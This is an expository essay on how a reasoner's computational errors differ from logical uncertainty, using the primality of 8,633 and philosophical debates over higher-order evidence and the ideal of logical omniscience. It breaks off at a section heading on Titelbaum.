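# Errors in a Reasoner's Own Computation, and How They Differ from Logical Uncertainty

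## What a reasoner has not computed and what it has computed wrongly

A reasoner is any agent, human or machine, that reaches conclusions by a physical process of inference. It can fall short of logic in two ways. It may not yet have worked out what follows from what it knows, which is called logical uncertainty and has a sizeable literature in philosophy, mathematics and computer science. Or it may have worked something out incorrectly because it slipped, its method contains a bug, or its hardware failed. Such computational errors raise the separate question of whether a reasoner's probabilities can represent faults in the machinery that computes them.

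Whether 8,633 is prime is a good test case because the answer is easy to get wrong, though a single multiplication confirms it. The number is not prime, since it equals 89 × 97. A reasoner that has not tried any divisions can still estimate the probability that it is prime. By the prime number theorem, the share of primes among whole numbers near N is roughly 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 0.11 near 8,633. The digits also show that 8,633 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Only 8 of every 30 consecutive whole numbers pass that test, and they include every prime of this size, so the estimate rises by a factor of 30/8, to about 0.41. That is a reasonable credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, that 8,633 is prime. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) includes this policy among the marks of good reasoning: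 where a reasoner lacks knowledge that bears on a logical claim, its credence should match the rate at which similar claims are true. A credence of 0.41 is logical uncertainty in the strict sense, an intermediate credence in a claim that arithmetic already settles, held because the reasoner has not yet done the computation.

Suppose another reasoner tests 8,633 by trial division, dividing it by every prime up to its square root, which is just under 93. That takes 24 divisions, from 2 to 89, and only the last leaves no remainder. But the reasoner takes 89 × 97 to be 8,623, notes a remainder of 10 and concludes that 8,633 is prime. This is a computational error, which means that the actual process departed from the procedure it was meant to carry out.

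Finally, suppose a reasoner finds the factors of 8,633, multiplies them back correctly, and concludes that the number is composite. It then hears from a source it trusts that its arithmetic is impaired today. The calculation contains no error, but the reasoner now has a reason to think it might, and so doubts it.

A reasoner can reach a false conclusion without making a computational error, and an error can lead it to a true one. Suppose a reasoner testing whether 8,633 is prime has correctly tried every prime up to 83 and has only 89 left. Between 8,000 and 9,200 there are more than 130 primes, and only three composite numbers (8,633, 8,989 and 9,167) have no prime factor below 89, so its credence that 8,633 is prime should be about 0.98. It is then highly confident of something false, although it has made no mistake. A reasoner that answers "composite" because it thinks 7 divides 8,633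 (the remainder is 2) is correct only because of an error.

An online chat from July 2006, which Peter de Blanc published in *Infinite Certainty* (2008), shows both shortfalls within minutes of each other. De Blanc asked his chat partner how likely it was that 81,241 is prime. The man said "Very" without calculating, but would not bet on it. He was willing to bet on small numbers, and agreed to pay $100 if he ever found out that 7 was not prime. They then moved on to larger numbers. The man, who had been awake for a day, judged sixteen numbers correctly, turning down 27, 33, 39 and 49, and then accepted 51, which is 3 × 17. He was also wrong about 81,241, which is 137 × 593, but that answer was an unchecked guess, and a poor one, since the density rule gives a probability of about 0.33. For 51 he had a method, which he had apparently just used on 33 and 39, and he misapplied it.

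### Why a coherent reasoner is certain of all logic

The standard theory of credences has two core rules, which Hanti Lin sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. The first covers credences at a single time. Given a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is actual, no possibility may have a negative credence, the credences of all the possibilities must sum to 1, and the credence of a proposition must be the sum of the credences of the possibilities in which it is true. Credences that follow this rule are coherent. The second rule, conditionalization, covers learning. When a reasoner learns E, it sets its credence in every possibility that conflicts with E to 0 and multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Its new credence in a hypothesis H is then its old credence in H given E, which is P(H and E) divided by P(E).

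A coherent reasoner is certain of every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in every possibility and its credence is therefore the sum of all the credences, which is 1. A contradiction holds in no possibility, so its credence is 0. The same reasoning applies to arithmetic as long as every possibility on the list respects the rules of arithmetic. In each of them 8,633 is 89 × 97, so a coherent reasoner has credence 0 that the number is prime before it has done any division. Garrabrant and colleagues show how odd this is with the 87,653rd digit of π. If A implies B, the axioms require at least as much credence in B as in A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The requirement to be certain of every logical truth, and to believe everything that follows from what one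 believes, is usually called logical omniscience.

One prominent defence of the axioms is an argument about bets, which treats a credence as a price. A reasoner with credence 0.75 in A will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true. If it also has credence 0.30 in the negation of A, it will pay $30 for the opposite ticket. Exactly one of the two tickets pays $100, so the reasoner has spent $105 and loses $5 whatever happens. For empirical claims, this sure loss seems to reveal a real defect in the reasoner's opinions. But a reasoner with credence 0.41 that 8,633 is prime also faces a sure loss. It will pay $41 for a ticket worth $100 if the number is prime, and anyone who knows the factors can sell it that ticket and keep the money. Garrabrant and colleagues, crediting the philosopher Ellery Eells, point out that the bookmaker needs only a logical fact that the reasoner lacks. The sure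 loss therefore shows that somebody else has finished the computation, which seems a weak reason to call the reasoner irrational.

Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, finds it absurd that the only rational credences about the trillionth digit of π should be 0 and 1, as the probability axioms require, when 1/10 seems perfectly rational. Some defenders of the axioms reply that the axioms describe an ideally rational agent. Dogramaci doubts that even such an agent would know the digit, because knowing the expansion of π seems to him a matter of speed and memory rather than rationality.

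Simply allowing the 0.41 also creates a problem, however. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki article on a discussion forum, illustrates it with a bet on whether the googolth digit of π is odd. Suppose the bettor has credence 0.5 in each answer. One of the answers is false, and in classical logic a logical falsehood implies anything, including that the bettor wins $1 billion, so the bet would be worth at least $500 million. Nobody reasons like this, but a theory that permits intermediate credences in arithmetic needs an account of which consequences a reasoner may draw from a claim that may turn out to be impossible, and the probability axioms do not supply one.

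### Why certainties never come down

Conditionalization also makes certainties permanent. Suppose P(H) = 1 and the reasoner learns some evidence E whose prior credence is above 0. Since P(not-H) = 0, P(E and not-H) = 0 too. So P(H and E) = P(E), and the new credence in H is P(E) divided by P(E), which is 1. In terms of the two-step procedure, every possibility in which H is false already has credence 0, and scaling up leaves it at 0.

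There are ways around this for ordinary facts. Mathematicians have a more general form of conditionalization that handles evidence with a prior credence of 0. It can undo an empirical certainty, such as a scientist's certainty about an instrument reading she later finds she misread. William Harper and Isaac Levi also proposed axioms for changing certainties, which other researchers reinterpreted as the standard axioms of belief revision theory, which deals with all-or-nothing belief (Lin 2022, *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*). None of this helps with logic and arithmetic, because any updating method that produces coherent credences still gives every logical truth credence 1.

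If the reasoner that missed the factor 89 gives "prime" credence 1 and learns only by ordinary conditionalization, it will stay at 1 even when a colleague sends it the factors. A reasoner that found the factors correctly is certain of a truth, but it also has a problem, because no news about its own condition can make it less certain.

### What more computing time can and cannot do

The credence of 0.41 and the doubt about a correct factorization therefore both lie outside the standard theory, for different reasons. The 0.41 violates the axioms because the reasoner has not yet done something it knows how to do. Give it time for 24 divisions, done properly, and the violation disappears. In the words of the LessWrong article on the digit of π, "only expenditure of finite computational power" separates the uncertainty from certainty. (That is right for digits of π and for primality, which a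 finite procedure decides. It is not true of every mathematical claim.)

The reasoner that hears about its impairment has nothing left to compute. Its credence of 1 in "composite" is what the axioms require, and the news gives it reason to lower that credence, which neither rule permits. Philosophers call such news higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether one's reasoning on a question was sound, in contrast to first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses a standard case, citing the philosopher David Christensen. A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond the one in her plan. She then sees from the altimeter that she is at 10,500 feet, where lack of oxygen can impair judgment without the sufferer noticing. Her calculation may have been correct. A coherent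 pilot can have a credence below 1 that she has enough fuel, because her gauges could be wrong. But the altimeter reading gives her reason to doubt the step from the gauge readings to that conclusion, and this step is arithmetic, in which the axioms require a credence of 1.

Redoing the calculation may not help the pilot much, because the same doubt applies to her second attempt. She could check her oxygen level with a pulse oximeter, or radio the readings to someone on the ground. If that person had already reached the same conclusion from the same readings, the pilot's altitude would give them no reason to abandon it, because this kind of higher-order evidence concerns a particular reasoner. Both remedies add something from outside the reasoning she has cause to doubt, which extra time alone does not.

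Repeating a computation helps against random slips, which may well not recur, but not against systematic bugs. If a reasoner misses the factor 89 in one run out of fifty, and an error in one run doesn't change the probability of an error in another, then three runs will all miss it once in 125,000 times. But a program whose built-in list of primes lacks 89 will call 8,633 prime on every run, so a thousand runs in agreement add nothing to the first. The bug is also hard to find by testing, because the program is right about more than 99.9% of the numbers below 9,409 and wrong about only four (7,921, 8,633, 8,989 and 9,167). Since it gets those four wrong every time, its reliability, the probability that a conclusion is correct given the kind of question and the conditions, depends heavily on how finely one sorts the questions.

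The two are not always easy to tell apart. The man who bet on 51 seems to have slipped because he was tired, given that he had just handled 33 and 39. Yet a reader who commented on de Blanc's post needed about a minute to see that 51 is 17 × 3, so perhaps 51 looks prime to many people, and a rested man might have made the same bet. Fatigue also makes the two harder to distinguish, because it raises the chance of a slip in every run made that day. Three agreeing runs by an exhausted reasoner are therefore weaker evidence than the calculation with independent errors suggests.

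A reasoner also usually can't look up how often it should expect to be wrong. According to the essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, there is little evidence beyond anecdotes about how often published proofs fail and in what ways. One anecdote in the essay, from the philosopher Haim Gaifman, is that Marin Mersenne wrongly believed 2⁶⁷ − 1 to be prime. We can't tell from the belief alone whether Mersenne miscalculated or guessed.

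Dogramaci's theory is loose enough to allow the 0.41, but as it stands it leaves the case of self-doubt open. He holds that a credence is rational if and only if the reasoning behind it followed correct rules. These rules merely permit a conclusion, and sufficiently strong reasons against the conclusion cancel the permission. This account works well for the reasoner that has not divided yet, and under it, the one that missed 89 is at fault for failing to follow a rule. But the reasoner that found the factors followed every rule, and the news of its impairment is a reason to distrust its finding, not a reason against 8,633 being composite. Dogramaci also declines to say how strong a cancelling reason has to be.

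There are five competing answers. Christensen accepts that respect for logic and respect for evidence of one's own fallibility are both ideals of rationality and that they can conflict. A logician who proves a theorem and then learns that someone may have drugged her cannot live up to both. Others hold that an ideally rational agent should stay certain of logic whatever it hears about itself. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that any evidence such an agent could have entails the logical truth in question, so it is hard to see how that evidence could count against that truth. A third, more practical approach is to treat a conclusion as the reading of a fallible instrument and trust it as far as the instrument's reliability warrants. In agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, some researchers treat reasoning errors as another kind of logical uncertainty. They can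 draw on logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims much as a betting market sets prices. The fifth answer is to model the reasoner itself as a noisy process that, given 8,633, returns "prime" with some probability and otherwise "composite".

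## The view that logic and self-doubt are conflicting ideals

A logician proves a fairly complicated theorem, checks the proof several times and finds nothing wrong. The probability axioms require her to be certain of the theorem. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy’s Law Apply in Epistemology?*, argues that she shouldn't be, because she knows from balancing her checkbook that she can miss a mistake even after repeated checks. She should not, for instance, bet her house against a nickel that the proof is correct. If the house is worth $400,000, that bet makes sense only if the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 8 million, and few people's records of checking their own work support a figure that low.

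Christensen calls the theorem T and uses M for the claim that, in believing T, the logician has come to believe something false through a cognitive mistake. M entails that T is false, so her credence in not-T has to be at least as high as her credence in M. If her credence in M is 0.001, her credence in T can be at most 0.999, and any credence in M above 0 takes her credence in T below 1. M requires more than a slip in the proof, since a flawed proof can still arrive at a true theorem. If one in a hundred such proofs contained a slip, and half of those ended in a falsehood, her credence in M should be 0.005.

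Critics of the axioms usually complain that no human being could satisfy them. Christensen thinks this complaint is weak, because an ideal can be useful even if nobody reaches it. No car is perfectly efficient, but a car that comes closer is better, other things being equal. He worries, however, that this defence may fail for coherence, because being certain of T seems to make the logician's beliefs less rational, even though she may be able to be certain of it.

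### How the doubt spreads to ordinary claims

Christensen shows that a logician whose credences in theorems fall below 1 cannot keep the axioms for everything else. Suppose the logician has credence 0.01 in not-T and 0.30 in C, a contingent claim (one that logic leaves open), such as that it will rain tomorrow. Since T is a logical truth, not-T cannot be true, so "not-T or C" is true in exactly the cases in which C is true. The axioms therefore require a credence of 0.30 in "not-T or C". But not-T and C cannot both be true, and when two claims exclude each other, the axioms require the credence in "one or the other" to be the sum of the two credences, which is 0.31. No single credence in "not-T or C" satisfies both requirements, even though it is a contingent claim.

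The same thing happens whenever a reasoner is unsure whether one claim entails another. Let P be the claim that a box contains 8,633 coins, and Q the claim that all the coins in the box can be laid out in a rectangle with several rows and columns. P entails Q, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. A reasoner that is only 98% sure of the factorization might give P a credence of 0.50 and "P and Q" a credence of 0.49. Those two claims are logically equivalent, so the reasoner violates the axioms, which require the same credence in both, even though neither credence looks like an opinion about logic.

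### Whether the proof can remove the doubt

The logician could object that her proof gives her the best possible reason to be certain of T. T entails not-M, so her proof of T is also a proof that no mistake has led her to a false belief in T. She should therefore give M a credence of 0. Christensen calls this the certainty argument.

He answers it by changing the story. Before working on the proof, the logician had coffee with a friend named Jocko. Her palms are sweaty, which she attributes to excitement. Then a trusted colleague comes in and says that Jocko has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of those who take it highly prone to reasoning errors, while the other 1% are immune. Those affected notice nothing wrong with their thinking, and most notice only that their palms are unusually sweaty. It would be highly irrational for the logician to stay certain of T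 after hearing this. Yet the certainty argument applies as before, since she still has what looks to her like a proof. An argument that would justify ignoring the colleague must contain an error, and because it doesn't depend on how strong the doubt is, it also fails against the doubt raised by the checkbook.

One could defend the argument by saying that only the immune may use it, because they have a correct proof and the others only think they do. Christensen agrees that the two groups differ, since the susceptible person made a mistake before she heard about the drug and the immune person did not. But he denies that this allows the immune person to disregard the report. Being immune feels no different from being impaired, and the evidence that she has made a mistake is as strong for her as for anyone else. This seems right about the evidence, but it doesn't settle whether a correct proof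 could outweigh that evidence. Schwarz, Declan Smithies and Michael Titelbaum argue, in different ways, that an ideally rational agent keeps its certainty.

Christensen finally considers a person who has never made a mistake in arithmetic or logic, even in balancing a checkbook. She still could not be certain that such mistakes are impossible for her, and if they are possible, it is hard to see how she could be certain that none has occurred. Her doubt might be too small to matter in ordinary life, but it would keep her credence in T below 1.

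### Why a reasoner that never errs is also affected

This might be a problem only for fallible people. Coherence could still describe an ideally rational agent that never reasons badly, even if it does not know every fact, as long as it is also certain that it never reasons badly. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel held a view of this kind in 1987. His "ideal intellects" are coherent and certain that they are coherent. They are also certain and correct about what their credences are, and they trust their future credences.

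Sobel supported the last condition partly with a betting argument. Suppose an agent is coherent but has only 0.99 credence that it is. It will consider it fair to bet that it is incoherent, losing $1 if it is wrong and winning $99 if it is right. A bookmaker who examines its credences can see that it is coherent, offer the bet and collect the dollar. If the agent is incoherent, the bookmaker can use the ordinary sure-loss bets instead. So an agent with any doubt about its own coherence will lose money to someone who knows only its credences.

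Christensen replies that this is a different kind of loss. In the standard argument, the agent loses money in every logically possible case. Here it loses only because it is coherent, a contingent fact that the bookmaker happens to know, and anyone can lose a fair bet to someone with better information. Sobel could object that coherence is a matter of logic, since it follows from a full list of an agent's credences. Christensen's reply still holds for a coherent agent that doubts its coherence. Such an agent must be unsure what some of its credences are, which is a contingent matter, because if it were certain of the full list, it would also be certain of everything that follows from it, including its own coherence.

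It is also hard to see what could make an agent certain of its own perfection. A long record without mistakes is not enough, because an agent can reason flawlessly up to some moment and then err. Introspection is not enough either, since an agent can't notice some of its own impairments. Christensen allows that reasoners may be entitled to presume they are rational without any evidence, but he thinks this presumption would fall far short of certainty.

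A defender of coherence can make a narrower claim, that the agent needs to be certain only that it has not erred about T. Since not-M follows from T by logic alone, perhaps the agent can doubt its reasoning in general and still be certain of each theorem. Christensen replies that if the agent can be certain of T, it can be certain of 10,000 theorems, and certain for each that it has not fallen into a false belief by mistake. If it keeps track of them, it then has excellent reason to think that it has accepted 10,000 theorems in a row without one such error. But it started with only moderate confidence in its ability to recognize theorems. Even an agent that expected to get 999 theorems in 1,000 right, with independent errors, should put the chance of 10,000 successes in a row at about 1 in 22,000. The agent would have to believe that it had been amazingly lucky or that something else had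 guided it, and it has no evidence of either.

The agent also cannot conclude from its run of successes that its ability is better than it thought. That would be like a driver who reads the fuel gauge to find out how much fuel there is, reads it again to find out what the gauge shows, and takes the match as evidence that the gauge is accurate, even though this procedure could not have produced a mismatch. An agent can learn about its reliability by having others check its proofs or by finding its theorems in a logic book. Proving the same sentences again also gives some evidence, because the second attempt might have come out differently.

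The argument is strongest against an agent with serious doubts about itself. If the doubt is tiny, the run of successes is no longer surprising, since an agent that expects one error in a billion theorems should be very confident of getting 10,000 right. Christensen thinks the case of moderate doubt shows that confidence in a theorem depends on confidence in the faculty that produced it, so even a small doubt must make at least a small difference. He applies this even to the claim that everything is identical to itself. An ideal agent might find every theorem as obvious as people find that one, but it still could not completely rule out that a drug or a demon was making a falsehood seem obvious.

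### Logic, evidence and integration

Christensen traces the problem to three requirements, each of which he finds attractive. LOGIC requires a reasoner's credences to satisfy some version of the probability axioms. EVIDENCE requires the reasoner's beliefs, at least about contingent matters, to be proportional to its evidence. INTEGRATION requires the reasoner's beliefs about a subject to reflect its beliefs about the reliability of the processes that produced them.

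The drugged logician can satisfy any two of these, but not all three. If she stays certain of T while admitting that her reasoning may be impaired, she violates INTEGRATION. She can remove the mismatch by being certain that her reasoning is fine, but then she violates EVIDENCE. Lowering her credence in T violates LOGIC. Christensen calls the result Murphy's Law for epistemology, after the saying that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. If she might have made a mistake about T, her belief about T falls short of some ideal, whether or not she has made one.

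Christensen considers two kinds of agent that might escape the conflict. The first is an omniscient god, which could perhaps be certain of its own perfection. But its credences would match the facts, so it would be little use as a model of rationality, a large part of which is responding well to incomplete information. He leaves open whether some lesser being could satisfy all three requirements, though he can't describe one. The second is an agent that never doubts itself because it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. Christensen compares it with a person who is absolutely certain that it is four o'clock because her watch shows four, and who has never considered that the watch might be wrong. This agent is defective too, because it fails to think of a possibility that bears on its beliefs.

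Christensen still regards coherence as an ideal. Scientists want theories that are simple and also fit the data, and they don't stop valuing simplicity when a simpler theory fits worse. More coherent credences are likewise better, other things being equal, and those other things include EVIDENCE and INTEGRATION. It seems to him mostly a question of words whether to call an agent "ideally rational" when making the best of its evidence leaves it incoherent.

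Theorists can also keep using coherent agents as models, as long as they stop describing them as ideally rational. They can stipulate that the agent has no beliefs about its beliefs, that it is certain of its own perfection, or that it ignores its fallibility when it considers theorems. All three are rational defects, but stipulating one of them makes it simpler to study how logic constrains credences. Theorists already make a similar simplification in the usual betting arguments, where they assume that an agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally, though nobody thinks such an agent is especially rational.

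### Reasoning from certainty to doubt

This way of using idealized agents works less well for learning. A coherent agent that learns by conditionalization is a good model of how someone should respond to the news that her watch is unreliable, but a bad model of how the logician should respond to the news about the coffee. If the logician is coherent, her credence in T is 1 given any evidence, so the report about Jocko doesn't change it. Leaving EVIDENCE and INTEGRATION out of the model doesn't help, because they determine how far her credence should fall.

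She needs certainty-reducing reasoning, which rationally lowers a credence of 1. A theorist can avoid needing it for ordinary facts by never letting evidence reach credence 1, but the axioms require credence 1 in theorems.

Christensen discusses a possible repair that adapts an idea of the philosopher Daniel Garber. To model agents that discover logical connections, Garber treated claims of the form "A logically implies B" as ordinary facts that an agent could be uncertain about. The logician could likewise treat "the sentence T is true" as a fact about a sentence, and ask how probable it is given that she seems to have a proof and may have been drugged. This gives a sensible answer for T. But Garber's agents must still be certain of all the tautologies of propositional logic, the logic of words like "and", "or" and "not". Christensen sees no reason why the drug wouldn't affect proofs of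 those too.

His other objection is that the repair counts only the fact that she *seems* to have a proof, so whether the proof is any good makes no direct difference. Christensen imagines two people who become highly confident of the same conclusion, Cherry through her usual flawless reasoning and Kelly through her usual blunders. Both have had little feedback, have found a few errors in their checkbooks, and think equally well of their own abilities. They therefore have equal reason to doubt themselves, yet Cherry's confidence seems more rational than Kelly's.

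A more radical option is to stop requiring credences to satisfy the axioms and to lower certainties by a separate rule. The reasoner sets aside the details of its reasoning and estimates how often the conclusions it reaches in this way, with this much confidence, are true. If that rate differs from its credence, it normally adopts the rate as its credence. For example, a reasoner that is certain of its factorizations and learns that 2% of them are wrong should lower its credence in each one to 0.98, unless it knows something more specific. If it knows that it confirmed a particular factorization by multiplying the factors, and that 99.9% of the factorizations it confirms this way are right, its credence in that one should be 0.999.

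The rule also corrects an odd result of the axioms. Someone who is certain on a mere hunch that 8,633 is composite has the credence that the axioms require. Suppose a careful reasoner has so far ruled out only 2, 3 and 5 as factors. About 59% of the numbers of this size that pass that test are composite, so it gives "composite" a credence of 0.59, which is not what the axioms require. If the first person's hunches about such numbers carry no information, about 59% of her "composite" hunches will be right, and the rule lowers her credence from 1 to 0.59 as well. The rule does not help Cherry, though. As long as she and Kelly have the same information about how reliable they are, it assigns them the same credence, again regardless of how well each of them reasoned.

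### Evidence that one is usually wrong

The drugged logician has reason to be less than certain of a theorem, but Christensen's later paper *Epistemic Akrasia* describes someone who has reason to think that a logical truth is probably false. Berto, a philosophy student, is helping to test a drug that makes people almost always judge valid arguments invalid and invalid ones valid, while feeling perfectly clear-headed. He has watched videos of himself on the drug, confidently giving one wrong answer after another. Today he takes some pills that are a placebo, though he has no way of knowing that. He then looks at a valid argument and correctly sees that the conclusion follows. Christensen argues that, given what Berto knows about the drug, it is most rational for him to believe that the argument is probably invalid.

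If people on the drug get 19 arguments in 20 wrong, and Berto had no prior reason to expect one answer over the other, his credence that the argument is valid should be 0.05, but the axioms require 1. So a person can reason perfectly, respond to the evidence as well as anyone could, and still end up almost as far as possible from the correct credence.

Berto's case also suggests an answer to the problem about Cherry and Kelly. For Christensen, responding rationally to the argument includes both judging it correctly and allowing for the drug, so Berto's impression of the argument is not just another piece of evidence, like a meter reading. If the argument had been invalid, a rational Berto would have seen that and concluded that it was probably valid. Whether the argument is valid therefore still affects what he should believe, although the drug evidence reverses the effect. A blunderer who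 reached Berto's conclusion by misjudging the argument and then forgetting about the drug would deserve less credit. That gives a reason to rate Cherry above Kelly, but it doesn't provide a formula for the drugged logician's credence.

The later paper also explains more fully why even perfect reasoners are open to this kind of doubt. Christensen argues that working out a proof is a psychological process, and such processes can malfunction whatever their subject matter. An ideal reasoner's processes never do, but that is a causal fact about one part of the world, and no one can know such a fact by pure reflection. He is answering a view like the one Titelbaum defends, that experience could never count against a logical truth because neither the truth nor its proof depends on any facts about the world. Christensen replies that this view considers only the agent's thinking about logic and leaves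 out the agent's thinking about itself. He adds that this doubt differs from more familiar kinds. News of the drug limits how far the reasoner may rely on a particular stretch of its own thinking. It isn't evidence that T is false, and it isn't quite like learning that the lighting in a room makes white tables look red.

Smithies has suggested that an ideal agent could be certain of T while doubting that it had reasoned its way to T properly. Christensen doesn't see how that could be ideally rational, and Mattias Skipper makes a similar point. Berto accepts a theory of rationality that implies his own belief is irrational. His case therefore also raises the dispute over epistemic akrasia, which is about whether anyone can rationally hold a belief while judging it irrational.

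### Whether the conflict can be dissolved

Knoks (2021), in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, argues that even if the logician must violate some ideal whatever she does, it doesn't follow that rationality makes impossible demands on her. He uses a related case about all-or-nothing belief, in which Sherlock Holmes correctly concludes from the clues that the maid committed a murder. Holmes then learns that Professor Moriarty has put a drug in his tea that distorts the judgment of 95% of detectives without their noticing. Holmes is one of the 5% who are immune, but he doesn't know it.

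Suppose the clues support the belief that the maid did it, while the news about the tea supports the belief that Holmes's evidence doesn't support her guilt. (Some philosophers deny that total evidence can be misleading about itself in this way.) If Holmes ought to believe what his evidence supports, he ought to have both beliefs. But a requirement of coherence between levels, similar to INTEGRATION, prohibits believing a conclusion while also believing that one's evidence doesn't support it. Since Holmes ought to believe that his evidence doesn't support the maid's guilt, it seems to follow that he ought not to believe she did it, even though he also ought to believe it because his evidence supports it.

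The last inference goes from "he ought to be such that if A, then B" and "he ought to be such that A" to "he ought to be such that B". Knoks replaces the logic that permits it with a weaker one. He treats the requirements as ideals that other ideals can override, and distinguishes them from what a person ought to do all things considered. To work out what a person ought to do all things considered, one finds the largest groups of applicable ideals that the person can satisfy together. The person ought to do only what follows from every such group, given the facts of the case. Suppose someone has promised to dine with each of two twins on the same evening, and can keep either promise but not both. He ought to dine with one of them, but it is not true of either twin that he ought to dine with that one.

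Holmes is in a similar position. He can satisfy any two of the three ideals that apply to him, and every pair implies that he ought to have at least one of two beliefs: that the maid did it, or that his evidence doesn't support this. He may hold either belief or both. Any of these responses is fully rational, because he has done everything he ought to do all things considered.

A drawback of this view is that the same evidence permits Holmes either to believe that the maid did it or to withhold belief. Critics of such permissive views object that his choice would then be arbitrary, and that he could apparently switch back and forth as he liked. Knoks replies that cases like this are rare, and that some arbitrariness is familiar from practical life, as when a rescuer can save only one of two people. He also offers a version in which ideals have weights. Saving a drowning child outweighs keeping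 a promise to meet a friend for dinner, and one epistemic ideal may likewise outweigh another. If a security camera had filmed someone who looked just like the maid committing the murder, and the drug was only known to disrupt complicated reasoning, Holmes might rationally keep his belief. If the case against her rested on a long chain of inference, he might have to give it up. Knoks thinks the original story contains too little detail to settle the matter.

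Unless the ideals are weighted, this solution fits the drugged logician badly. She too can satisfy any two of three ideals, so by the same method it would be fully rational for her to ignore the news about the coffee and remain certain of T, a response Christensen considers highly irrational. To exclude it, EVIDENCE and INTEGRATION must together outweigh LOGIC in her case, and the method gives no reason why they should. The method also covers only belief and its absence, while the logician needs a degree of confidence in T. Ranking the ideals might establish that her confidence should be below 1, but not how far below.

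## The view that a rational agent stays certain of logic

Christensen's logician lowers her credence in a theorem T when she hears that her coffee may have contained a drug that impairs reasoning. Defenders of coherence can agree that a human should do this, but they deny that an ideally rational agent should, because such an agent sees everything that follows from its evidence, and T follows from any evidence.

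In *Christensen on ideal rationality*, Schwarz argues that the report "Jocko drugged my coffee" entails a logical truth T just as surely as "my proof looks fine" does. The report about the coffee also entails that any derivation of T ends in a truth, so Schwarz doesn't see how it could call for less confidence in T.

Under this argument, an ideal agent can still have evidence that its reasoning is unreliable in general. It can also suspect that it multiplied 89 by 97 wrongly and that a second slip cancelled the first. But as long as it remembers concluding that 8,633 is composite, nothing it learns can support the claim that this conclusion was false. If it has forgotten which answer it reached, it can reasonably wonder whether that answer was right.

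Ordinary reasoners are in a different position. Suppose someone has a subtly faulty proof that T is false and doesn't spot the mistake. Her evidence entails both that T is true and that the proof is faulty, but she can't see this, so she should have some confidence that T is false. Schwarz is inclined to agree with Christensen about such people.

### Certainty that does not come from a proof

Christensen asks how an ideal agent could be sure that the faculty behind its certainty was working. Schwarz thinks this question rests on the false assumption that the agent got its certainty from a faculty. On his view, a coherent agent is certain of T simply because it is coherent. It needs no proof, so evidence about how reliably it proves things has no bearing on T. "Reasoning is a sign of cognitive imperfection," he writes, which is why the usual models of ideal rationality don't include it.

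This also gives him an answer to Christensen's argument about the 10,000 theorems, in which an agent seems to learn that it is reliable merely by trusting itself over and over. An ideal agent could still test its reasoning faculty by constructing proofs and comparing the results with answers it already has, rather than relying on the faculty to check itself. Suppose the agent initially considers two hypotheses equally likely, that the faculty gives the right verdict on 99% of sentences and that it does so on only 50%. After ten right verdicts in a row, the odds are about 926 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis.

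The reply's weak point is the phrase "because it is coherent". Coherence describes the agent's credences but doesn't explain how the agent came to have them or why they stay coherent. Christensen can therefore ask whether the agent should be certain that whatever produces and maintains them is working. The reply succeeds only for an agent whose credences need no such explanation.

### Having a justification and holding a well-founded belief

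Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, explains what justifies the certainty. He first has to show why logic differs from empirical fact, because the philosopher Richard Foley had objected that if knowing all of logic is an ideal, so is knowing every empirical fact, and nobody thinks rationality requires that. Smithies replies that a demon who fakes a person's sensory experience gives her false beliefs but can leave her perfectly rational, whereas a demon who makes contradictions seem true to her damages her rationality itself. He admits that some philosophers don't share this intuition.

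He gets further support from an earlier book by Christensen. A hiker knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but she fails to conclude that she is in danger. Her friend at home doesn't conclude it either, because he doesn't know about the cub. Only the hiker has reasoned badly. Someone who corrected every lapse like hers would eventually become logically omniscient, whereas the friend could reason perfectly and still not know about the cub.

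Smithies explains the difference by where the justification comes from. Beliefs about the world are justified by experience, which can mislead. A logical truth is itself the justification for believing it, so everyone has conclusive justification for believing every logical truth, even if they haven't proved it or have been drugged. He argues for this only for logic, but expects it to extend to arithmetic.

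On that view, a lucky guesser seems to be as justified as someone who has a proof. To separate them, Smithies distinguishes having justification for a claim (propositional justification) from holding a well-founded belief in it (doxastic justification). A person has justification when she has sufficient reason to believe the claim, even if she doesn't believe it. Her belief is well founded if she also holds it through good reasoning, which means that her habits of belief are sensitive enough to whether she has justification. Suppose one person has factored 8,633 and another has guessed that it is composite. Both have the same justification, but the guesser would just as readily have said that 8,641, a prime, is composite, so only the first person's belief is well founded.

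On this account, self-doubt damages only the well-foundedness of a reasoner's certainty. The logician who hears about the coffee still has conclusive justification for T, but she can no longer use it to be certain in a well-founded way. If she reasons "T is certain, so I have made no mistake about T", she is reasoning just as she would if she had made a mistake in her proof. Smithies can therefore agree with Christensen that she mustn't dismiss the report in this way, while denying that the report weakens her justification.

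An ideal agent may reason in this way, because it would never do so about a falsehood. Smithies accepts that a drug could make the agent non-ideal, but the risk of this is not itself a defect, just as the risk of insanity is not insanity. The agent also doesn't have to be certain of its own perfection. If it gets strong evidence that it has taken the drug, perhaps it should conclude that it reasoned badly and arrived at a truth anyway. It then stays certain of T while doubting that its certainty is well founded. Smithies regards that combination as harmless, though he thinks nobody's evidence could justify them in believing both T and that they lack justification for T.

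He concludes that an ideal agent can satisfy all three of Christensen's ideals, and that only imperfect agents have to trade them off. This is hard to reconcile with INTEGRATION as Christensen worded it, which requires beliefs to reflect one's opinion of the processes that produced them. An agent that is certain of T but thinks its reasoning about T was probably faulty does not seem to meet that requirement. It does meet a weaker requirement, that its beliefs fit its opinion of what it has justification to believe.

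### Titelbaum's argument from akrasia

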